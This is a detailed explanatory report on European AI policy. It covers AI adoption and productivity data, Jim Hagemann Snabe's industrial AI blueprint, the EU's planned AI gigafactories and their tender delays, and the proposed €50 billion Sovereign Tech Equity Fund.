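The 4% is also a one-off rise in the level of productivity, not a yearly growth rate. A firm producing €100,000 per worker would produce €104,000 after adopting AI. If the same gain applied everywhere, raising the share of output from AI-using firms from 37% to 75% would make the average worker about 1.5% more productive. That would help a slow-growing economy but not transform it. More capable models and deeper use could bring larger gains than firms had achieved when the data were collected.

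In October 2026, Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, published a second study, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026). It also found that productivity and AI adoption rise together. Its statistical method removes differences that stay constant over time, such as one country always being richer than another. But the method does not rule out that rising productivity leads to more AI use, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the 4% estimate.

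Colajanni found that the types of AI most strongly linked with productivity were image recognition and process automation, which are suited to factories and warehouses. The most common use in Eurostat's data is text analysis, and the EIB's 37% covers only generative tools. The most widespread uses may therefore not be the ones that help most, which gives some support to von der Leyen's emphasis on the factory floor. Colajanni also found that smaller companies were behind larger ones in every country she studied.

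A 4% average gain is consistent with a survey in which four out of five users see no benefit yet. Managers may not notice a gain that small among everything else that affects a year's results. It may also be that a minority of firms gain a lot and most gain almost nothing.

### Why Finland is ahead

In its results for Finland, the EIB (2025) credited the country's "strong commitment to innovation and digital transformation". Investment figures support the point about innovation, as 56% of Finnish firms invest in developing or introducing new products, processes or services, compared with 32% across the EU. Companies that often change what they sell or how they work have more opportunities to try new tools.

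The digital half of the explanation is less convincing, because Finnish firms use advanced digital technologies at about the EU average rate. Easier access to finance does not explain the lead either, since 9.6% of Finnish firms had trouble getting the finance they wanted, compared with 6.1% across the EU.

Finnish companies seem to face fewer practical obstacles. Only 22% said digital infrastructure held back their investment, half the EU share, and the figure in Denmark was almost the same. Only 4% of Finnish firms devote more than a tenth of their staff to complying with regulation, compared with 11% across the EU. Such conditions probably help firms adopt AI, but they are not enough. Hungarian firms complained even less about digital infrastructure, yet only 21% used generative AI.

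### The 2030 target

The Commission wants 75% of EU businesses to use AI by 2030, The Sun Malaysia reported when the Commission presented its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025. But the EU's 2022 Digital Decade programme, which set the 75% goal in law, counts any company that uses at least one of cloud computing, big data or AI.

For AI alone, Eurostat's figure, which the Commission used for its baseline, was 20% of EU businesses in 2025. That share would have to rise by 11 points a year to reach 75% in 2030. If it rose by 6.5 points each year, as it did in 2025, it would reach only about 52%.

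A straight-line projection may be too pessimistic, because the spread of technology often speeds up before it levels off. The number of businesses using AI grew by almost half between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the EU would pass 75% in 2029. Denmark gained about 14 points in one year from an already high level, so at least one country has managed the necessary pace. But Romania, Poland and Bulgaria were still below 9%.

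Von der Leyen's 37% is the wrong measure of progress toward the target, although it would make the target look about half met. The target counts every business equally, so meeting it depends mostly on small companies that do not use AI. Getting large manufacturers to use AI more deeply could raise Europe's output considerably while hardly changing the adoption rate.

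## The Special Envoy's plan for industrial AI

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a plan for getting AI into Europe's factories, hospitals and farms. The plan, which he calls a blueprint, contains ten initiatives with aims for 2030. Snabe argues that the societies that use AI best will gain more than those with the most powerful models. His recommendations do not bind the Commission or the EU's leaders.

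Snabe had planned a conventional report for March 2027. He told reporters that AI was developing too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to build the momentum needed to be among the leaders in developing and using industrial AI responsibly. That period would end between late November 2027 and late May 2028. Euronews' headline, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), describes a much harder task than the one he set.

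Snabe chairs Siemens, a German engineering company that sells industrial AI. MLex's *Siemens chairman appointed as new artificial intelligence advisor to EU heads* (2026) reports that the envoy role is unpaid and runs until March 2027. On 4 June 2026 the Commission said that Snabe would suspend his seats on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, and that it had set safeguards for his return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Five days later, Bertuzzi's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament were raising concerns about a possible conflict of interest. Snabe still chaired Siemens when he delivered the blueprint, and the company could profit from public support for industrial AI. That is a good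 reason to check his recommendations against other evidence, but not to dismiss them.

### The ten initiatives

Snabe starts from three principles: AI must preserve human agency (people's ability to make their own choices), deliver real value and shared prosperity, and serve people. Hardly anyone would object to these principles, and they offer little help in deciding which projects deserve funding.

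Six of the initiatives cover sectors in which Snabe thinks Europe can lead, and four cover layers of the technology that industrial AI depends on: models, governance, energy and compute, and semiconductors. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Each initiative has an aim for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. The Commission's announcement, relayed in EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), gave a number for only one aim, the 15% compute share.

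The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists all ten initiatives. The right-hand column below is based on the general division of powers in the EU.

| Initiative | Main aim | Who would probably have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Health, life sciences and pharma | Preventive and personalised healthcare | Commission for funding; national governments for use in hospitals |
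| Transport | AI-powered and autonomous transport | EU lawmakers for vehicle approval; national governments for traffic rules |
| Advanced manufacturing | More competitive factories | Companies, with Commission funding |
| Agri-food | Resilient, connected food production, including precision agriculture | Commission for funding; leaders for the farm budget |
| Defence and space | Responsible, next-generation systems | National governments as buyers; leaders for large EU sums |
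| Robotics | A new European industry | Companies and Commission; EU lawmakers if safety rules change |
| AI models | Globally competitive European models | Commission for research funding; leaders for large EU sums |
| AI governance | Choice, auditability and human agency | Commission for guidance; EU lawmakers for binding duties |
| AI compute | 15% of the world total by 2030 | Companies, EU lawmakers and leaders |
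| Semiconductors | A stronger role in advanced chips, including a European chip design house | EU lawmakers, through the Chips Act 2.0, and national governments |

Snabe also names four "enablers", which are changes that would help all ten initiatives:

- simpler rules
- more data sharing
- certification of AI models
- targeted financing

Certification could help small companies in particular. A hospital or parts supplier rarely has the staff to test a model itself, and a trusted certificate would save each buyer from repeating the tests. But certification takes time, and Snabe wants faster progress.

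### What a 15% share of world compute would require

Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, and Snabe wants it to have 15% by 2030. B.T. gives both percentages without specifying how computing power is measured. It could be measured by the total processing speed of all AI chips or by the electricity that AI data centres can draw. The two measures can give different shares because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

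The definition of "European" matters even more. If the share covers every data centre on European soil, an American company could raise it by building in Finland, without giving Europeans control over the machines. If only European-owned capacity counts, the target is much harder to reach. It also matters whether the United Kingdom is included, as it is in the blueprint's figures for AI models.

Tripling a share takes much more than tripling capacity, because other regions are building too. Europe's capacity would have to grow three times as much as the world total. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute today and Europe has 5 of them:

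| World total in 2030 | Europe's 15% | Growth in European capacity | Europe's part of all new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 units (only Europe builds) | 17 units | 3.4 times | 100% |
| 400 units | 60 units | 12 times | 18% |
| 1,600 units | 240 units | 48 times | 16% |

If the world total doubles every year for four years, as in the last row, Europe's capacity would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year. Europe has under a twentieth of the world's compute today and would need about a sixth of everything added from now on.

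The Commission already had a plan to triple the EU's own AI infrastructure, which Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* described in April 2025. Tripling it is a far smaller task. If Europe went from 5 units to 15 while the world total rose to 400, its share would fall below 4%.

Snabe's plan relies partly on projects already under way, namely 19 AI Factories (smaller computing centres with EU support) and up to seven gigafactories. Electricity may be as hard to obtain as money. The commentator Pieter Cleppe responded that there can be no AI without cheap and plentiful energy, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on Financial Times reporting. More efficient chips would help, but a twelvefold rise in compute would still need far more power and many new grid connections.

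The target therefore looks very ambitious for four years. Inviting large American cloud companies to build more in Europe would probably be the fastest way to get close to it, but it would do little for the independence that EU leaders also want.

### Preventive healthcare

Healthcare presents a different difficulty, because the EU can help create a medical tool but cannot make hospitals use it. The Commission made health a priority sector in September, according to ICT&health's *Europe moves to accelerate AI adoption in healthcare*. Von der Leyen later said European innovation must reach "our hospitals, factories and farms in months". At the press conference with Snabe, she pointed to Germany, where doctors use AI to tailor kidney cancer treatment to each patient.

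Take a company that wants to sell software for spotting early signs of cancer in scans. It would have to get through four steps, and each of Snabe's enablers could help with at least one of them:

1. The company needs scans from many patients, preferably in several countries, so that the software works for different populations and machines. More data sharing would help. The European Health Data Space, an EU law from 2025, sets up a system for this, but most of its rules on reusing records for research and development only start to apply in March 2029.
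2. The software needs approval as a medical device. One approval is valid throughout the EU, so simpler rules and faster certification could save months.
3. Hospitals have to buy the software and fit it into the work of their doctors. Targeted financing could pay for trials.
4. A public health system or insurer has to cover the running costs. The EU treaties leave the organisation and funding of healthcare to national governments.

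The Commission can work on the first three steps, though it cannot change a law on its own. It has little influence over the fourth. So twelve months might be enough to fund pilot projects in willing hospitals, but probably not to change care across 27 countries.

Speed also has a drawback in preventive medicine, because most of the people tested are healthy. Suppose doctors screen 10,000 people, of whom 50 have a disease. A tool that finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people would catch 45 patients and alarm about 500 others. About one in twelve of those flagged would be ill. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on what happens to the other eleven, and finding that out requires trials. European scientific academies have worked since 2024 on how to evaluate such products and use them safely, according to EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare*.

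### Does the best user of AI gain more than the best builder?

In his recommendations, Snabe expects the winner to be the society that is best at putting AI to work responsibly, rather than "the region with the most powerful AI," according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

He has a practical reason to prefer this contest, since Europe is far behind in the other one. The blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the United Kingdom. According to 凤凰网's summary, Snabe argues that once AI moves into the physical world, it needs engineering knowledge, good industrial data and real sites to work in. Europe has all three. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* makes a similar case and advises companies to start from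 concrete business problems, since manufacturers now expect measurable results and a quick return instead of pilot projects.

Snabe could be right because an economy's gain from AI is roughly the share of output from firms that use it, multiplied by the average gain at those firms. If one region has the best models, which make firms 6% more productive, but only 40% of its economy uses them, it gains 2.4%. If another region has weaker models, which make firms 4% more productive, but 70% of its economy uses them, it gains 2.8%.

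The result changes if the best models improve much faster than the others. If the best models made firms 12% more productive, the first region would gain 4.8% without any new users. The second would gain only 4% even if every firm used its weaker models. So Snabe's claim depends on European firms having access to models that are close to the best.

That access is uncertain, as the American cut-off in June showed, and China has proposed export controls of its own. On the day she received the blueprint, von der Leyen warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". Successful adoption would increase the danger, because a factory that has rebuilt its production around a foreign model has more to lose from a cut-off than one that never adopted AI.

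China is also a problem for Snabe's argument, because it is strong at both building and using AI. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, according to 凤凰网. Siemens has seen the fastest uptake of its industrial AI agent, Eigen, in China. Europe's industrial base is therefore an advantage over countries with little manufacturing, but much less of one over China. The United States does not neglect using AI while building it either, since American firms that use generative AI apply it in more parts of the business than their European counterparts do.

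Snabe is probably right that Europe would gain more in the next few years from using AI more widely and deeply than from trying to overtake the leading American developers. But this is a weak argument for giving up on European models, and he does not make it. He recommends European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, two fields in which being behind is especially harmful. Last year's model is good enough for a camera that checks bottles, but it may not protect a bank from attackers who have this year's.

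The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* goes further and calls for Europe to match its global peers on AI investment, including skills, energy and compute. It presents digital sovereignty as leverage rather than self-sufficiency. On that view, Europe needs to have something that other countries would not want to lose in a dispute.

### The Apply AI strategy

The Commission already had a policy for spreading AI before it appointed Snabe. On 8 October 2025, it presented the Apply AI strategy, which covers the public sector and about ten industries, including healthcare, manufacturing, construction and culture, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry*. Snabe lists fewer sectors, leaving out construction, communications and culture, adding space and robotics, and treating energy as part of the technology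 that AI needs.

By April 2026 the Commission had earmarked €1 billion for calls for funding proposals under Apply AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. Spread evenly over ten industries, that would be €100 million each for the whole EU, which can pay for demonstrations but not for large-scale adoption. The strategy also includes a "grand challenge" for frontier AI and a European network of AI-powered medical screening centres, which Snabe's health initiative could build on.

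Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* criticises the EU for concentrating infrastructure spending on a few large projects, scattering its efforts to promote adoption, and doing little to connect the two. A gigafactory could then open without enough European customers, while companies that want to use AI struggle to find suitable computing power. Snabe partly answers this criticism by putting sectors and compute in one plan. Getting the people who fund data centres to plan together with those who will use them will be harder.

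The Commission announced the blueprint two weeks after the planned date of the Apply AI Summit. In the announcement, it mentioned its newly proposed Sovereign Tech Equity Fund but not any result from the summit.

### What happens to the blueprint next

The public and industry can comment on the recommendations until 22 January 2027. Wilman (2026) reports in *Speciale blauwdruk* that the Commission will assess in March whether AI needs further rules or measures. The leaders plan to meet at Alden Biesen on 5 February. They could discuss Snabe's ideas there, but probably before the Commission has said which ones it supports.

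A second part may follow. The published blueprint's file name includes "Part A", and the Commission described its contents as initial recommendations. The Commission gave no date for a Part B when it announced the blueprint, but March 2027 would be a natural time, since the comments will be in by then and Snabe's term ends that month.

EU law does not require the leaders to approve any of the ten initiatives. The Commission can start on its own with guidance, pilot projects and calls for proposals under existing programmes. Binding rules, for example on certifying models, would need a new law. If the Commission proposed one after its March review, ministers and Parliament would probably still be negotiating when Snabe's 12 to 18 month period ended. It would be quicker to add his ideas on chips and compute to the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which are already under negotiation.

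The leaders matter most for the expensive initiatives, which depend on the next long-term budget. That money becomes available in January 2028 at the earliest, thirteen months after Snabe's warning.

Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, reported that the Special Envoy's blueprint also includes proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state. EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every government, so a single government can usually block them, and welfare systems are mostly national. These proposals would therefore need the leaders' support more than any of the ten initiatives.

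## The seven planned AI gigafactories

Snabe's compute target relies partly on the EU's plan for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. By 6 December 2026, the EU had not chosen any sites. It had extended the bidding deadline several times and was still accepting bids.

### What a gigafactory would be

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) requires a medium gigafactory to have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips and a large one at least 100,000. EuroHPC JU, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys and runs supercomputers with national governments. It counts chips in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a newer chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that hosts the most powerful of today's AI factories,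 has about 24,000 chips.

The sites would open smaller and expand later. The starting sizes below come from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary June briefing for bidders. The EU sums come from the Commission's July announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number planned | Up to 4 | Up to 3 | Up to 7 |
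| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money for opening | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | €4 billion |
| National money, if it equals the EU's | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so a site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts. Newer chips could do the same work with perhaps half the power, or about 70 megawatts. That is close to an estimate for the planned Spanish site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, which would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes (Alexandre, 2026, *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*). If a home uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours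 a year, the site would draw about 72 megawatts on average.

Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would own and run the sites. Each group needs a lead member established in the EU and controlled by EU citizens or entities. In the June briefing, EuroHPC JU also asked for average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience of building and running an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts. A full-size gigafactory would probably draw more than ten times that much power, so a group could qualify without having built anything close to that scale.

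Researchers, public authorities, start-ups and large companies could use the sites. Customers from outside Europe could also use them if they come from countries the EU considers like-minded. High-risk users from elsewhere would need EuroHPC JU's approval.

The 19 existing AI factories are mostly public facilities built around EuroHPC supercomputers, and they give start-ups and small companies free support. The network spans 16 countries and represents €2.6 billion of investment, less than an average gigafactory would cost. A gigafactory, by contrast, would be a business whose owners would have to earn back their investment.

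### From €20 billion to €30 billion

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. She had four sites in mind. The EU later raised the number to seven because a first, non-binding round in 2025 drew strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. In Dublin she spoke of seven sites and about €30 billion, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported.

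The total grew by half while the number of sites grew by three quarters, so the average per site fell from €5 billion to €4.3 billion. The Commission has estimated that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion.

"Mobilised" money combines what the EU and national governments would spend with what they hope private investors will add. The €30 billion consists of up to €5 billion from the EU, about €5 billion from national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, a Czech report on the delays, says the Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion of public money, which looks like a cut. But the Commission had always used the word "mobilise", so the original €20 billion was probably never meant to be all public.

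When the call opened, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. That is about 3% of the €30 billion headline figure. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget.

The EU and the host government would promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction directly, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explained. The EU can spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment on these purchases, and the host government must spend at least as much. The owners therefore have to raise the money for construction first, but they can show lenders that they have guaranteed customers.

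The 17% limit probably also explains the €30 billion figure. At 17%, a large site would need €5.9 billion of computing equipment to claim the full €1 billion of EU money, and a medium site would need €2.9 billion. Four medium and three large sites add up to €29.4 billion, so the headline figure is close to what investors must spend to collect all the public money on offer. Buildings and grid connections would add to this, since the limit applies only to computing equipment.

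### Who chooses the sites

The legal basis is Council Regulation 2026/150, which national ministers adopted in January 2026. It expanded EuroHPC JU's role beyond supercomputers to include gigafactories. Eighteen EU countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, then signed an agreement to buy computing time together. The nine that did not sign include the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Romania.

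The selection has five main steps:

1. Each government says how much it would pay for a site on its own territory and whether it would support a medium or a large one. It pays only if a site there wins.
2. Consortia submit bids, including prices for computing time.
3. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids on technical quality, benefit to Europe, finances, size and price.
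4. EuroHPC JU's governing board ranks the bids and picks the winners. Good bids that miss out can go on a reserve list in case more money turns up.
5. The winners sign contracts and have up to 18 months to start operating.

In answers to governments' questions before the call, EuroHPC JU wrote that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. Governments still have some influence over the final decision, because the countries that take part in EuroHPC sit on its governing board. But a prime minister cannot legally promise a gigafactory to a particular town.

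Several groups have said they intend to bid. Spain's consortium wants one of the three large sites. Its members are the Spanish and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid three days after the Dublin meeting, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). In the Czech Republic, České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is building near Prague.

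### A deadline that keeps moving

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Earliest date that EuroHPC JU had planned for the call |
| 30 July 2026 | Call opens, with bids due on 12 November |
| October 2026 | Deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for medium sites moves to 4 February 2027 |
| Late November 2026 | Deadline for large sites moves to 30 December |

Nobody had submitted a bid before the October extension, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is less worrying than it sounds, because three weeks were still left and companies rarely submit multi-billion-euro bids early. The November change was more awkward, because EuroHPC JU told bidders that it would discard everything already in its system and they would have to resubmit. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid, complained that another unexpected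 delay did not look very professional.

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported on 30 November that the Commission still expects to announce winners in early 2027. That is plausible for the large sites but leaves little time to judge the medium ones. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the aim in July was to have sites running by mid-2028. If the winners sign contracts in June 2027 and use all 18 months, the sites would open in December 2028. Expanding them to full size could take another year.

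### Why the plan is late

Money is the best-documented cause. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites so that national governments could finish their budget procedures and submit firm commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Stanciuc instead blamed the fight over the EU's next budget. The two problems are connected because a government that wants a large site has to offer up to €800 million for the expansion, to match EU money that does not yet exist.

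The slow start may have made it harder for governments to fund gigafactories. According to a Council of the EU paper, they could use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund only if they met a deadline in August 2026. The call left them one month to do so, instead of the six they would have had if it had opened in February.

Under the rules EuroHPC JU described in June, national commitments become binding six weeks before bids are due. For medium sites, that would be 24 December. Governments may therefore have to commit around the time their leaders try again to agree on the EU budget.

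Europe has enough electricity for seven gigafactories. At full size they would together draw roughly 400 to 850 megawatts, less than 0.3% of the EU's average electricity use. Getting 100 megawatts to a single site by 2028 is harder. In crowded areas such as Dublin and Frankfurt, new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. The EU's new rules on faster grid permits should help, but probably too late for sites due to open in 2028.

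The price of electricity matters less than the wait for it, because the owners could tolerate a high bill but could not leave their computing equipment switched off for two years. At €100 per megawatt-hour, the Spanish site's power would cost about €63 million a year. A large site's computing equipment would cost about €1.2 billion a year if the owners wrote off €5.9 billion over five years.

Local opposition adds to the uncertainty. Environmental groups and a trade union formed a campaign against the Móra la Nova site over its water and energy use. Ramon López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, compared such a site to a petrochemical plant rather than a car factory and questioned whether it was viable (Castaño, 2026, *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial*). The Catalan government still gave the site final planning approval in November (Castaño, 2026, *Llum verda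 urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial*). In September, the Spanish bid was still far from ready to meet the EU's deadlines, according to *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026). The later extension for large sites was meant to give bidders more time, so Spain is one of the countries it could help most.

There is little evidence that a chip shortage has delayed the call so far, but one could delay construction because nearly all suitable chips come from American companies with customers around the world. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware, but these letters do not reserve any chips.

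The pricing terms also give bidders a good reason to ask for more time. In the June briefing, bidders were asked to quote a price per chip-hour for the whole contract, including the expansion. A company would have to set a price in early 2027 for chips it might buy in 2029, without knowing what they will cost or whether the EU will have the money for its share.

Public purchases would cover at most about a third of the cost of the equipment, and private customers would have to cover the rest. The consortia must show that such customers exist, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. If investors put in €20 billion and want it back within five years, the seven sites would need at least €4 billion a year from private customers, plus enough to cover electricity, buildings and any profit. Finding enough customers is probably the hardest part of a bid.

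### How a site compares with an American one

The average gigafactory, at €4.3 billion, would be small by American standards. In February 2026 Meta began building a one-gigawatt data centre in Lebanon, Indiana, and put the investment at more than $10 billion (about €9 billion), twice the cost of an average gigafactory. Meta's figure probably excludes most of the chips, which usually cost far more than the building.

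Power is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on what each budget includes. The Indiana site would have about seven to fourteen times the power of one large gigafactory, and more than all seven combined. Meta is building several such sites, and it is only one of the big American AI companies.

The European sites can still be useful to smaller users. A university or start-up that needs 1,000 chips does not benefit from having another 99,000 at the same site. But a European developer that wanted to train a model to compete with the best American ones might need a whole gigafactory for months, and the other users would have to wait.

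### Would anyone use them?

Open Future, a European think tank, argues that the EU is betting on demand that may not come. It points out that the tender lets large international cloud companies be major early customers, and that the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from some of the tender's sovereignty conditions. So the companies most able to fill the sites may be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Open Future also questions whether European researchers and companies will need computing centres of this type and size. Smaller or specialised models, for example, might run well on much smaller systems.

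Part of the industry shares the concern about hyperscalers but still wants the sites. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, backed the plan in a March letter for the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies. The association asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia that non-European hyperscalers dominate or control, and to give European users priority. The rule that an EU-controlled company must lead each consortium meets much of the first request, but a hyperscaler could still rent a large part of a site without owning any of it.

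The Commission answers doubts about demand by saying that European developers want to build more than they can afford. In Dublin, von der Leyen called for more investment in chips and computing power and said that many of Europe's AI start-ups do not get the financing they need, B.T. reported. Macron also called for European AI companies to have access to computing power within Europe.

There is some evidence of demand. Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise have signed agreements with České Radiokomunikace and together want tens of megawatts from the planned Czech site, according to Sedlák. That would fill a large part of a medium gigafactory. But signing up customers for one site is much easier than for seven that open at about the same time.

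New data centres will not help start-ups that need affordable compute if they charge a market price the start-ups cannot pay. The public share is more useful to these companies, because EuroHPC JU will favour bids with low prices for public users and governments can pass their computing time on cheaply or for free. That share could be close to a third of the total, or up to 200,000 H100 equivalents at full size, about eight times what JUPITER has. Governments have said much less about who would use this computing time than about where the sites should go.

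The purchase model limits what taxpayers can lose. They pay nothing if a consortium never finishes its site, and private investors carry most of the risk of unused capacity. The public could still pay for five years of computing time that few people use. Expanding in stages offers some protection because the EU could see how much the first 220,000 chips are used before paying for the rest. EuroHPC JU weakened that protection by planning to assess and price both stages together, before any site has opened.

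### What leaders could settle in early 2027

EU leaders plan to meet at Alden Biesen on 5 February, the day after bids for medium sites are due. By then they should know roughly how many consortia applied, but probably not who won.

The leaders' main power is over the €4 billion for expansion. If they agree on a long-term budget that includes it, the winners can plan for full-size sites. If they cut that money or keep arguing over the budget, the EU could still open seven sites with the money it already has, but each might stay at 25,000 or 40,000 chips. Four of the sites would each be about the size of JUPITER. Each leader can also make sure that their own government pays its share, which no other EU country can do for them. The leaders could press ministers and national regulators to connect the winning sites to the grid quickly.

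EU leaders cannot choose the winners, move a site to another country or change the conditions for bids already submitted. EuroHPC JU's experts will judge whether the business plans are realistic, and its board will decide how many of the seven sites to support. If too few good bids arrive, the board could support fewer than seven, whatever the leaders say in February.

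## The €500 billion estimate, the new equity fund and the 2028–2034 budget

The €30 billion gigafactory plan is small next to the investment of at least €500 billion that von der Leyen called for in Dublin. The Commission has since proposed a new €50 billion fund that would buy stakes in European technology companies. Taxpayers might supply about €7 billion of that, but their contribution depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which leaders failed to agree on in November.

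### What the €500 billion is for

News reports differ on what the €500 billion would buy. B.T. and EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) described it as investment in computing power. An Austrian agency report, trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), gave computing power and European frontier models as examples and attributed the figure to new Commission estimates. Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* described it as the investment needed for technological independence in AI.

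Twelve days later, the same figure covered technological sovereignty as a whole, including quantum computing. The Commission now estimates that this would cost about €500 billion, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the finance site HedgeCo.Net that draws on Politico's reporting.

If the €500 billion is only for computing power, it would pay for almost 17 times the gigafactory plan, or about 10 million H100 equivalents at the same cost per chip. If it also covers chip factories, cloud services, model development and quantum computers, far less would go to data centres. Most reports of von der Leyen's remarks are closer to the narrow meaning, but the Commission's later use of the figure fits the broad one.

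The reports of her remarks also give no period for the €500 billion, and the annual amount depends heavily on it. Spread over the four years to 2030, €500 billion would be €125 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the EU's economic output. Over the seven years of the next budget, it would be about €71 billion a year, or about 0.4%.

The reports also do not explain how the Commission reached the €500 billion figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Such a round number is probably more a guide to the scale of the problem than a costing. Von der Leyen said the money would come from private investors and the next long-term budget, but the reports do not give the split.

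EconoTimes rightly called the €500 billion a stated need and not an adopted funding goal. The EU's existing goal is to mobilise €200 billion for AI through InvestAI, and it is unclear whether that money would count towards the larger sum.

### The proposal von der Leyen promised

Von der Leyen had promised her financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting, which was the European Council on the budget on 26 November. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (廖, Xinhua, 2026) and *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) both describe long arguments over money at that summit, but neither mentions a plan from her for financing AI.

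The closest thing to such a plan is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission announced on 25 November, the day before the summit. InternetUA's *ЄС планує створити фонд на €50 млрд для інвестицій у ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Financial Times reporting, links the fund to von der Leyen's promise and reports that the Commission plans to present the details to leaders at Alden Biesen in February.

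The fund is therefore probably only the first part of her proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that €50 billion would be a tenth of what full technological sovereignty requires. Unless the Commission offers more in February, the leaders will be discussing a plan that covers only a tenth of the estimated €500 billion.

### How the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would work

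The fund would buy shares in companies or provide similar financing. A company that sells shares does not have to repay the money, as it would with a loan, and its investors share in its profits or losses. That suits an AI developer, which may have to spend heavily on computing power for years before it makes a profit.

The European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, can invest up to €30 million in a company, and the newer Scaleup Europe Fund can invest up to €300 million. A Commission official quoted on HedgeCo.Net said "larger tickets", meaning bigger single investments, were missing. A €50 billion fund could make 100 investments of €500 million each.

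*EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, and that officials worry its best start-ups move abroad or sell to foreign buyers when they need money to grow. Science|Business reports that European companies struggle to find financing at home once they need close to €100 million.

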